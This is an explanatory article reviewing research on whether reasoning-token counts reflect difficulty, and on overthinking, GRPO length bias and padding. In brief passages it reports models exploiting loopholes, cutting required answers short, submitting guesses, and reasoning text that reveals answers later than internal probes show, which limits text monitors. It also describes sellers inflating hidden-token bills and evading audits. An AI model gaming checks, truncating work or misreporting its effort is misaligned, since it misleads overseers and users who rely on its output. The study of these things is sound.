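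Compared with the arithmetic results, this is better evidence that pretrained models can adjust to difficulty on less familiar tasks, because the seed questions use invented procedures. But the correlations are high partly because each point averages 40 questions. The test also compares only variants of the same questions, so it doesn't show that a coding question with a 5,000-token trace is harder than a geometry question with a 4,000-token trace.

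On individual questions, a model can even use fewer tokens when there is more to do. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,197 tokens on a question about squaring and 817, about a third fewer, on a composite question that required it to sum and then square. It was also right slightly more often on the composite question, 50% of the time against 38%, although with eight attempts that would be a difference of one correct answer.

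For additivity, Zhang and colleagues paired questions from different branches of mathematics, such as algebra and geometry, so that the work on one would not help with the other. This gave 250 pairs. They measured the average gap between the composite and the sum of its parts, as a fraction of the average sum:

nMAD = mean |*C*(*x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂) − *C*(*x*₁) − *C*(*x*₂)| / mean [*C*(*x*₁) + *C*(*x*₂)]

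A perfectly additive model would score 0. The 11 models scored between 0.322 and 0.528, so composites typically differed from the sum by a third to a half. Larger models were not consistently better. Some of the gap is random variation between runs, which can only increase an average of absolute differences. But chance alone would put composites above the sum about as often as below it, and most were below. Rewording the prompts made little difference. On pairs of common-sense questions, two of the three models tested scored clearly worse than on mathematics, and the third scored slightly better, at 0.475.

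The 1.5-billion-parameter model's results on two questions are an extreme example. One question asks how many assortments of six cookies someone can choose from three kinds, and the other asks for the remainder when a long polynomial is divided by *x*² − 1. When given each question separately, the model used an average of 2,177 reasoning tokens on the first and 3,547 on the second, and it always got both right. When given both in one prompt, it used 732 tokens instead of the expected 5,724 and got both right only a quarter of the time. In the trace Zhang and colleagues print, the model solves the cookie question and then adds up eleven terms of the polynomial in a single step, getting −1 instead of −10.

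Additivity also depends on training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on correct solutions chosen so that the length of each composite solution was close to the combined length of the separate solutions. Its nMAD fell from 0.528 to 0.314. Its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.6% to 52.4%, compared with 49.3% after fine-tuning on randomly chosen correct solutions. On the cookie and polynomial pair, it got both questions right 87.5% of the time and used 4,300 tokens, almost six times as many as before, although the questions were no harder.

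At best, token counts work like the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which but doesn't measure how much harder one is than another. For a given model, a higher average count often identifies the harder of two similar questions. But a task that takes 6,000 tokens isn't necessarily twice as hard as one that takes 3,000, and adding up the counts for the parts of a project doesn't necessarily give the difficulty of the whole. A long task may need much more reasoning than its total suggests, as the polynomial error shows.

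### Problems beyond the model's reach

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues tested five reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces. They examined 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the solver moves a stack of *N* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^*N* − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length.

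As the puzzles grew, the models used more reasoning tokens and their accuracy fell. Near the size at which accuracy reached zero, the models began to use fewer tokens, although most runs were well below the output limit. The drop in tokens was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A moderate token count could therefore come from a puzzle the model can solve or from one that is far too hard for it.

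*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, argued that the experiments had not shown a failure of reasoning. Some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible, since six or more pairs of people can't cross safely in a boat that holds three. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models had to list every move. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Listing all 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens, so changing the form of the answer cut the number of tokens by a factor of more than 60.

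Shojaee and colleagues accepted some of this and dropped the river-crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks from the revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking*. But they pointed out that models already failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which is solvable. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255, long before the output limit could matter.

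Lawsen also concedes that accuracy collapses well before the models reach their limits, and suggests that the models cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continues but "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This may explain why token counts fall on large puzzles, but the fall would still mislead someone using them to judge difficulty, whether the model stopped because it was lost or because the answer was tedious to write out.

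Accuracy may collapse simply because small errors accumulate over a long solution. If a model makes a mistake on 1% of moves, it completes 31 moves without error 73% of the time, 255 moves about 8% of the time, and 1,023 moves about once in 30,000 attempts. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this kind of explanation by asking for the first *c* moves of a ten-disk puzzle with scrambled labels, so that a memorised solution would not help. As *c* increased, accuracy fell as it would if random errors were accumulating. Shojaee and colleagues had found that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed when it always chose the most probable token, and was slightly worse than with random sampling. Random sampling is therefore not the main cause, but a model can make occasional mistakes without it. Accumulating errors do not explain why the models also reason less before giving long solutions.

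*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) asked for the solution a few moves at a time and again found a drop in total tokens at eight or more disks. In that set-up, a model that fails at a later stage has already used more tokens, so the total depends partly on how far the model got before failing. Average tokens per request is a more stable measure.

### What newer models do

The size at which accuracy collapses depends on the model and its settings. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on logic problems in their original wording and in an equivalent one. At medium and high effort, its accuracy was nearly perfect up to a problem size of 1,024. At size 2,048 and high effort, it was right 94% of the time on the original wording but only 65% on the equivalent one. The equivalent wording took fewer reasoning tokens than the original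 at low and medium effort but more at high effort, so ranking the two wordings' difficulty by token count would give different results depending on the setting.

Falling effort still occurs, though. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on HorizonMath, a set of 113 mostly unsolved problems. (This is Erik Wang of Stanford University, not the Han-yu Wang who reanalysed the human data.) Level 0 contains ten solved problems. Levels 1 to 3 contain open problems, ranging from those that known techniques would probably solve to those whose solution would be a major breakthrough. All the HorizonMath models in the table below ran at their highest reasoning effort.

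Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro used 12% to 26% fewer tokens at level 3 than at level 0. GPT-5.4 Pro's token use rose at level 1 and then fell by almost half. Ranking the levels by GPT-5.4 Pro's token counts would make potential breakthroughs look easier than problems people have already solved. Kimi K2.6 was an exception to the decline, using the most tokens at level 3. The levels also reflect the benchmark designers' judgement, and nearly all the figures come from one attempt per problem.

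Wang and colleagues could read the full traces of three open-weight models. All three changed strategy more often per thousand tokens as problems got harder. Kimi K2.6 went from 1.86 changes at level 2 to 3.41 at level 3. Wang and colleagues suggest that models abandon each approach sooner on very hard problems. In one failed attempt, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote "I'm going to fail. But I must output something" and submitted a guess. At most 1% of traces contained detectable loops, so the long traces were not just repetition.

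Using fewer tokens on such problems could be sensible. If a solution is out of reach, further reasoning uses compute and adds little chance of success, so even an ideal solver that weighed compute against reward would work longer as problems got harder but give up early on hopeless ones. On HorizonMath as a whole, failed attempts were longer than successful ones for every model with reported averages, by about a third for GPT-5.4 Pro and by a factor of 3.4 for GLM 5.1. A model can therefore use many tokens on a problem it narrowly fails and fewer on one far beyond its ability.

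Response length may also be a less reliable measure of difficulty when a problem has no definite answer. *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026) found that responses got longer as logical complexity increased if the premises settled the question. When the correct answer was "uncertain", lengths varied widely and followed two different patterns.

In a study of grid puzzles, by contrast, models used more tokens on the hardest puzzles than on the easiest. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 21 kinds of puzzle at four levels, from trivial to hard for humans, with five puzzles of each kind per level. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the easiest level to 5.7% at the hardest, while its average token count rose from about 4,150 to 19,900. The other three models each solved between 69.5% and 77.1% of the trivial puzzles and at most one of the 105 hard ones, and their token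 use rose with each level.

| Test | Model | Easiest level | Second | Third | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizonMath | Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.3 | 81.9 | 81.6 | 73.9 |
| HorizonMath | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.8 | 24.3 | 22.1 | 19.9 |
| HorizonMath | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.8 | 63.5 | 61.8 | 54.8 |
| HorizonMath | GPT-5.4 Pro | 34.9 | 51.2 | 40.9 | 26.9 |
| HorizonMath | GLM 5.1 | 56.1 | 67.9 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
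| HorizonMath | Kimi K2.6 | 59.2 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 64.1 |
| Grid puzzles | GPT-5 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 17.3 | 19.9 |
| Grid puzzles | Qwen3 235B | 10.3 | 19.0 | 23.1 | 23.6 |
| Grid puzzles | DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 20.6 | 27.0 | 36.8 |
| Grid puzzles | Kimi K2 | 10.6 | 29.7 | 43.8 | 61.3 |

*Average output tokens per problem, in thousands.*

The rise in token count slowed sharply for two of the models. Between the third level and the hardest, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 58.1% to 5.7%, but its token count rose by only 15%. Qwen3 235B went from solving 21% of the puzzles to solving none, while using only 2% more tokens. For these two models, the token count hardly distinguishes puzzles they sometimes solve from puzzles they almost never solve.

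The grid puzzles may not have been hard enough to produce a fall. People can solve even the hardest of them, whereas Shojaee and colleagues kept adding disks well past the point of collapse, and much of HorizonMath remains unsolved. The length of the answer may also matter. A completed grid is fairly short, but a Tower of Hanoi solution doubles in length with each added disk, which may make a model more likely to cut it short. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

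When a puzzle's size can be adjusted, an evaluator can check whether token use has begun to fall as the puzzle gets harder by giving the model a slightly smaller version. If the smaller puzzle takes more tokens on average over repeated runs, the original is probably past the point where token use peaks, so its lower count doesn't mean it is easy. An open mathematics problem seldom comes with a smaller version of known difficulty, which makes this check much harder.

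## Overthinking: reasoning that continues after the answer is available

A model can also overthink, which means it continues reasoning after the reasoning has stopped improving the answer. A token count doesn't reveal this, because two 8,000-token traces may end with the same correct answer even though one needed every token and the other needed only the first 1,000.

### Forced answering

Forced answering measures overthinking by cutting a reasoning trace short and making the model answer at once. (It can also help to catch cheating, because a model that has found a loophole may be able to answer suspiciously early.) Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, applied the method to six open-weight models. Their procedure has four steps:

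1. The model reasons about a question as usual, and the experimenter saves the trace.
2. A program splits the trace at blank lines and merges short neighbouring pieces until the steps average about 256 tokens.
3. For every cut *k* from 0 to *n*, the experimenter keeps only the first *k* steps, adds the marker that ends the reasoning, and has the model answer 16 times. Cut 0 keeps no reasoning, and cut *n* keeps all of it.
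4. The share of correct answers at each cut is *P*(*k*), which the experimenter plots against *L*(*k*), the number of reasoning tokens kept.

The first cut at which accuracy reaches its highest value is

*k*\* = min { *k* : *P*(*k*) = max *P*(*j*) }

where the maximum runs over all cuts *j*. Two measures follow from it:

overthinking ratio = 1 − *L*(*k*\*) / *L*(*n*)

accuracy degradation = *P*(*k*\*) − *P*(*n*)

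The overthinking ratio is the share of reasoning tokens that come after *k*\*, and accuracy degradation is how much accuracy the model loses by continuing to the end. Here is an invented trace of 2,000 tokens:

| Cut *k* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens kept, *L*(*k*) | 0 | 300 | 600 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Correct answers out of 16 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 14 | 13 | 12 |
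| *P*(*k*) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.8125 | 0.75 |

Accuracy peaks at cuts 2 and 3, so *k*\* is 2. The overthinking ratio is 1 − 600/2,000 = 70%, and accuracy degradation is 0.875 − 0.75, or 12.5 percentage points.

A drop from 14 correct answers to 12 could easily be chance, and the formulas make this worse because they use the highest of several noisy measurements. Suppose the true chance of a correct answer is 75% at each of 20 cuts. With 16 answers per cut, the best cut will show about 93% on average, so the formula will give a loss of about 18 points even though the true accuracy hasn't changed.

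Guan and colleagues checked how much this matters by recalculating their results with fewer answers per cut. The average accuracy loss was 11.07 points with four answers, 9.87 with eight, 9.34 with twelve and 9.03 with all sixteen. These four losses lie almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of answers per cut. If the line continued, the loss with unlimited answers would be about 7 points, so roughly a fifth of the reported loss may be sampling error. The overthinking ratio also fell, from 74.7% with four answers to 64.3% with sixteen, so the true ratio is probably lower still.

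### How much reasoning comes after the answer

The six models answered 963 questions, 16 times each. The questions came from the AIME competition, MATH-500 (easier competition mathematics), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science with four options per question) and LiveCodeBench (programming). The averages below give the four groups equal weight.

| Model | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy degradation |
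|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4,963 | 76.6% | 41.1% | 7.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 10,970 | 74.0% | 70.5% | 9.1 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 10,031 | 83.0% | 74.4% | 5.6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 8,548 | 58.9% | 66.7% | 13.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7,576 | 67.2% | 64.8% | 9.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 7,598 | 71.1% | 68.6% | 8.9 points |

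The results on MATH-500 show how total length can mislead. Qwen3-4B-Thinking averaged 5,793 reasoning tokens and GPT-OSS-20B averaged 1,400, although their accuracies were close, at 96% and 94%. Their overthinking ratios were 89.3% and 45.4%. Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate that Qwen reached its best accuracy after about 620 tokens and GPT-OSS after about 760, which suggests that nearly all of the fourfold difference in length came after the models had reached their best accuracy.

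Excess length doesn't predict lost accuracy. Averaged over the models, MATH-500 had the highest overthinking ratio, 78.8%, and the smallest loss of accuracy, 1.8 points, while GPQA-Diamond had a lower ratio, 61.4%, and the largest loss, 17 points. The overthinking ratios of two runs of the same model on the same question differed by 20 points on average, so a single trace doesn't reliably show how much of a model's reasoning is excess.

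If someone who knew the right answers stopped every trace at the best point, average accuracy would rise from 72% to about 81%. About 14% of the full token budget would be enough to match the accuracy of the full traces. Sampling error makes both results look better than they are, and nobody can stop traces this way in practice. Guan and colleagues also tested three published methods for deciding when to stop, and each fell well short of what its own strategy could achieve in principle.

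Caldarella and colleagues call overthinking verbose when the model reaches a correct answer and keeps it to the end, and harmful when it reaches a correct answer but ends with a wrong one. Qwen3's traces on GPQA averaged 125 steps, but a correct answer was first available after an average of 29. Harmful overthinking occurred in 22% of cases on GPQA and 33% on AIME 2025, though AIME 2025 has only 30 questions.

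Some of these cases are probably lucky guesses, because the experiment took one answer per cut and counted the first correct one. A model guessing at random among four options would have a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten cuts. Real answers from neighbouring cuts are similar, so guessing inflates the count by less than that, but the effect could still be considerable on GPQA. Guessing explains much less on AIME, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. On the visual benchmarks that made up most of the study, harmful overthinking was also more common on open questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), the reverse of what guessing would produce.

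Stopping reasoning traces early reduces verbose overthinking more easily than harmful overthinking. In one test, Caldarella and colleagues stopped each trace once its forced answer had stayed the same for two steps in a row. Average length fell from 17.2 steps to 5.1, but accuracy also fell, from 66.5% to 63.2%, and harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 14.1%. Some traces seem to reach a correct answer, settle on a wrong one and later recover, and stopping early prevents the recovery.

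Forced answering also gives an estimate of the minimum sufficient budget, which is the number of tokens before the first correct answer. These estimates agree moderately well between models, which suggests that they partly reflect the question as well as the model. But each estimate applies to one trace, and the same model might have reached the answer in fewer words. In older experiments on token complexity by Lee and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 81% of a set of mathematics questions correctly with an average of 586 tokens when told to think step by step, and 79% with 189 tokens when told not to use proper grammar. On MATH-500, its step-by-step answers averaged 635 tokens, but an average of about 172 would have been enough if every question had received exactly its estimated threshold.

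### What probes find inside the model

A forced answer shows what the model would say if interrupted. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced answers with two other ways to identify the answer a model is heading for. One was a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the model's final answer from its activations, the numbers its network computes as it writes. The other was a monitor, a second language model that read the reasoning so far and reported which answer, if any, the text indicated.

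They ran all three methods on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final choice with high accuracy from the start of the trace. The monitor could predict it only later in the trace. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how steeply the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace. A score near zero means the text reveals the answer about as fast as it forms inside the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, which has harder questions. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.435 and 0.227, so about half of its mismatch remained on the harder questions.

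For instance, when asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times. The probe's confidence in the final choice was over 90% from the start and never changed. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted the answer that fits Python 2. Its prediction changed around the point where the model wrote that the question was about Python 3. Both traces look like careful deliberation, but the deliberation changed the answer only in the second.

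Signs of hesitation in the text partly reflect real uncertainty. Boppana and colleagues looked at the 215 of 522 MMLU traces in which the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below it. Backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations appeared in 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% of the steps in the others. This fits the results on HorizonMath, where models changed strategy more often as problems got harder. The link holds for whole traces but not reliably for single steps. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a jump in the probe's prediction as elsewhere, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond, and GPT-OSS-120B's hesitation tended to come before the jump. How often a model backtracks may therefore be a better sign of difficulty than how much it writes, though nobody has compared the two across many kinds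 of task.

Stopping as soon as the probe is confident can cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. The savings depend on the confidence threshold. With a 95% threshold on MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 used 68% fewer tokens and kept 97% of its original accuracy. With an 80% threshold on GPQA-Diamond, it used 50% fewer tokens and again kept 97% of its accuracy, which would lower a score of 80% to about 78%.

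### Why an available answer is not a decision

Forced answering can't establish that the model "knew" the answer at *k*\* and only pretended to think after that. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, point out that such tests measure "which answer is available, not when the model decided". A model that gives option B a 40% chance and each of three alternatives 20% will answer B if forced to pick the most likely option, although it is far from certain. The interruption may even cause the model to commit to an answer. Caldarella and colleagues added text at each cut that began "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", written as if the model had said it.

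Later reasoning can also be useful without changing the answer. A proofreader may find no mistakes, but the author couldn't have known that beforehand. Similarly, the point *k*\* can be identified only afterwards, by someone with the answer key. When Carlon and colleagues took traces from Qwen3-14B that had reached a wrong answer and let them continue, 26% to 38% ended up right, compared with 20% to 30% when the model had to answer immediately. Between 36% and 56% kept the original wrong answer. Continuing therefore sometimes helped, and a model partway through a trace can't be sure whether its current answer is wrong.

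When a model is forced to answer partway through its reasoning, its answer does depend on the content of that reasoning. When Carlon and colleagues replaced a partial trace with one of equal length from a different question, accuracy fell by about 18 points for both Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options, Qwen3-14B was right 50.4% of the time with no reasoning, 60.0% when stopped at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192. The last figure is almost the same as its accuracy with full traces. About half the questions needed no reasoning, and about another quarter did. An average overthinking ratio doesn't show this difference between questions.

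### Whether length causes errors

Wrong answers tend to come with longer traces, as on the ARC puzzles and HorizonMath. *MolecularIQ* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, found the same pattern in the ten best models it tested and suggests that models write more when a problem is difficult for them. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) attributes the pattern to hard problems, and *ThinknCheck* (2026), a study of a small fact-checking model, also links longer traces to harder cases.

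Confusion alone can make wrong answers longer on average than right ones. Suppose a model makes an early mistake in 20% of its runs on a question. Those runs average 8,000 tokens, because the model keeps running into contradictions, and 30% of them end up right. The other runs average 4,000 tokens, and 90% of them are right. Suppose also that length has no effect on accuracy within either group. The wrong answers then average about 6,550 tokens and the right ones about 4,310, so the wrong answers are 52% longer even though length caused none of the errors. Cutting the long runs short would not help, and it might prevent some of them from recovering.

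Comparing one model's attempts at the same question rules out the question's difficulty as the reason longer attempts fail more often, but it doesn't rule out a slip that happens in some runs and not others. *SEER* (2025) compared attempts at a single programming problem. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the median failed trace had 9,489 tokens and the median successful one had 8,296. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared attempts at the same question across a set of questions. On questions that the model sometimes solved, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of the correct answers, and lower for much shorter or longer ones. On the easiest and hardest questions, length made little difference.

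Length is also an unreliable sign of error. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested several signals for predicting whether an answer is right. For every model, length became a less accurate predictor when carried over from one test set to another, and it transferred worse than any other signal measured.

Separating the two explanations requires an experiment that varies the length of the reasoning, such as the random token budgets Han-yu Wang proposed. Forced answering does this within a single trace. An early mistake is present at every later cut, so it can't explain why the model answers correctly at one cut and wrongly at the end. The loss of about 7 points that remains after allowing for sampling error is therefore good evidence that later reasoning causes some errors. It doesn't show how accurate the model would be if it had learned to write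 shorter traces.

For *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained many versions of three small models, of up to 4 billion parameters, varying only how strongly the training discouraged long answers. Accuracy often rose with average answer length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On AIME 2024, the best length-penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with over 12,000. To check whether the token limit was simply cutting off the longest answers, they doubled it to 64,000 for one model, and the pattern remained.

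The decline seems to occur because long reasoning makes models less consistent, without making them worse at finding the right answer. Nohara and colleagues drew 16 to 64 answers per problem and found that as traces got longer, the most common answer was right on more problems, even where the average accuracy of single answers had stopped rising. On a hypothetical problem, 40 of 64 answers might be right with moderate reasoning and 30 of 64 with long reasoning, with the other 34 scattered over many different mistakes. A single answer is then right less often with long reasoning, but the most common answer is still correct.

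On AIME 2025, however, the hardest of the four mathematics tests, accuracy rose with length throughout for two of the models, in one case from 13.3% to 21.5%, so the best length is probably greater for harder problems. A length penalty may also change other aspects of a model's behavior, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of length.

Instructions and effort settings can also change how long a model reasons. Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B about a token limit and asked it to be concise, which shortened its traces by 12% to 17%. When they compared answers at the same cut, accuracy was sometimes slightly higher and sometimes slightly lower with these instructions. With GPT-OSS, finished runs at low or medium effort were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than high-effort runs cut at the same length. At a cut of 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from cases where the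 lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not. High effort could still be more accurate when allowed to finish, so these results favor low effort under a tight token limit but don't show that longer reasoning does harm.

### How training produces excess length

Rewarding models only for correct final answers doesn't penalise them for using extra tokens, even on checks that change nothing. If another 1,000 tokens of checking raise the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 90.1%, training favours the checking. Boppana and colleagues similarly say that this kind of training encourages relevant and accurate reasoning but not brevity. Some of the checking may also help indirectly. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which reflection rarely changed the final answer, but training on examples that included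 it made models' first attempts more accurate.

A second cause lies in the arithmetic of a common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and each response *i* receives a reward *R*ᵢ, usually 1 if correct and 0 if not. GRPO then computes an advantage, which measures how much better a response did than the rest of its group:

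*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of *R*) / standard deviation of *R*

Training makes the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. In the original formula, GRPO averages over the tokens of each response, so each token in a response of |*o*ᵢ| tokens gets a weight proportional to

*A*ᵢ / |*o*ᵢ|

In a group of eight responses, four right and four wrong, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives the right responses an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Each token gets a weight of −0.001 in a wrong response of 1,000 tokens, but only −0.0001 in one of 10,000 tokens. Because longer wrong responses are penalised less per token, the model drifts towards longer responses when it is wrong. When it is right, it drifts towards shorter ones, because they get more credit per token.

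Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and proposed a correction called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It removes the division by response length. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, because that step gives extra weight to questions that are almost always answered correctly or almost always answered incorrectly. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each method. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the rewards had nearly stopped rising. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on five mathematics benchmarks much shorter. Responses still grew under Dr. GRPO while the rewards were rising, so the bias explains only part of the growth that researchers often take as a sign of improving reasoning.

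The balance between the two effects depends on how often the model fails. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that hard training questions produce more wrong responses, which adds pressure towards longer responses. This complicates using token counts to measure difficulty, because a model trained this way learns to write at length in failed attempts, and most failures come on hard questions. Its traces could then be longer on hard questions even if the extra reasoning did nothing to solve them.

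Later work disagrees about how large the bias is. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both correct and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses, as the explanation predicts. *R²PO* (2026) reports that, in a small test on 100 grade-school problems, early GRPO training lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens, about 5%, while correct answers stayed at 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effect is minor in GRPO, because correct and wrong responses roughly balance, and matters more in GSPO, a related method.

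The starting model also seems to matter. When Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the original formula, wrong answers became much longer than right ones. Training was more stable on a distilled DeepSeek model, whose responses to the same question varied much less in length. If all the responses in a group are about equally long, dividing by length changes little.

There is also no agreed replacement. One popular alternative weights every token in a group equally. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that this introduces its own bias, because longer responses, right or wrong, then have more influence on training. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO reduces the length bias but makes updates noisier. The paper also traces the bias to these averaging choices rather than to rewarding correct answers, so two developers can use the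 same reward and still end up with models whose wrong answers differ in length.

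## Padding: tokens added for reasons other than solving the task

A model that checks a correct answer five times may be overthinking or padding, and the text could be the same in both cases. The difference lies in the cause. An overthinking model continues because its training gave it little reason to stop. Padding appears because someone or something rewards the extra tokens themselves. The reward can come from a grader that prefers long answers, a seller's per-token price, an outsider's wish to slow a service down, or an employer who treats token use as productivity. (The quirk in GRPO that makes long wrong answers cheaper is a borderline case, since it favours length by accident.)

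### Graders that prefer longer answers

Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. The reward model learns from human choices, and people choose the longer response more often. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate of this tendency in which an AI annotator following a rule that favoured length matched 57.1% of the human choices in the Chatbot Arena preference dataset and 57.7% in PRISM, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

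A reward model commonly converts its scores *r* into a preference between responses *a* and *b* with the formula

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ₐ − *r*ᵦ))

If the longer response wins 57.1% of the time, a reward model that had learned only this pattern would score it ln(0.571/0.429) ≈ 0.29 higher. The advantage is small, but the length rule applied to over 96% of the pairs, so a model can gain it on almost every prompt. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the score, so the model can learn to write more even though nobody wanted it to.

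Some of the preference for longer answers is justified, because they can be more complete. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both made reward models worse at predicting human preferences overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people favoured the longer response.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) uses grade-school mathematics problems to separate length from correctness. Each reward model chose between a wrong answer and a correct one, which came in a concise version and a wordy version averaging 477 words. An older reward model based on DeBERTa picked the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Some state-of-the-art reward models picked it less often when it was wordy, which suggests that attempts to remove the bias had overcorrected. Training with a reward model can therefore make answers longer or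 shorter, and outsiders rarely know which reward model a developer used.

AI judges may favor long responses more than people do. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of spoken dialogue, reports a length bias of 17.3% for AI judges and 12.9% for human judges. All this evidence concerns responses that a judge reads, so it applies less to reasoning tokens, which a grader may never see.

### Sellers who charge for reasoning the buyer cannot see

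OpenAI and Google charge for hidden reasoning tokens, according to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), so buyers have to trust the seller's count. A dishonest seller could report tokens that the model never produced, which *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) calls naive inflation. The seller could also insert text that takes little compute to produce, or make the model write more. Only the last makes the model do more work, but all three raise the token count an outsider would use to judge difficulty.

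Sellers can gain from extra reasoning without lying about anything. Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, give an example with two sellers who each add 25% to their costs. The user values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02. The first seller can run its model with little reasoning or a lot:

| | Little reasoning | A lot of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
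| Accuracy | 70% | 90% |
| Seller's cost | $0.25 | $1.00 |
| Price | $0.31 | $1.25 |
| Seller's profit | $0.06 | $0.25 |
| User's gain after paying | $1.09 | $0.55 |
| Combined gain | $1.15 | $0.80 |

The second seller's best offer gives the user a gain of only about $0.38, so the user stays with the first seller in either case. The first seller earns four times as much by choosing more reasoning, even though the extra 20 points of accuracy are worth $0.40 to the user and cost $0.75 to produce. In simulated markets built from the measured accuracy and cost of Llama, Qwen and distilled DeepSeek models, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that this incentive made the outcome up to 19% inefficient compared with the best possible one.

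A seller can also inflate the count even when the buyer sees all the text, because the same string can be split into tokens in several ways. If a seller counted each letter of "silargloipe" separately, the bill would show 11 tokens instead of four. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that finding the plausible split with the most tokens is computationally hard, but that a seller can still overcharge buyers considerably by using a quick approximate method. The incentive to inflate the count disappears only if the price is proportional to the number of characters.

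Researchers have proposed audits, but sellers can get around them. In *CoIn* (2025), the seller commits to a hidden trace in blocks of 256 tokens, and an auditor checks whether sampled blocks are relevant to the answer. CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then passed the same checks by repeating the genuine trace, which inflated the count by 1,469% on average, enough to turn an honest bill of $100 into $1,569.

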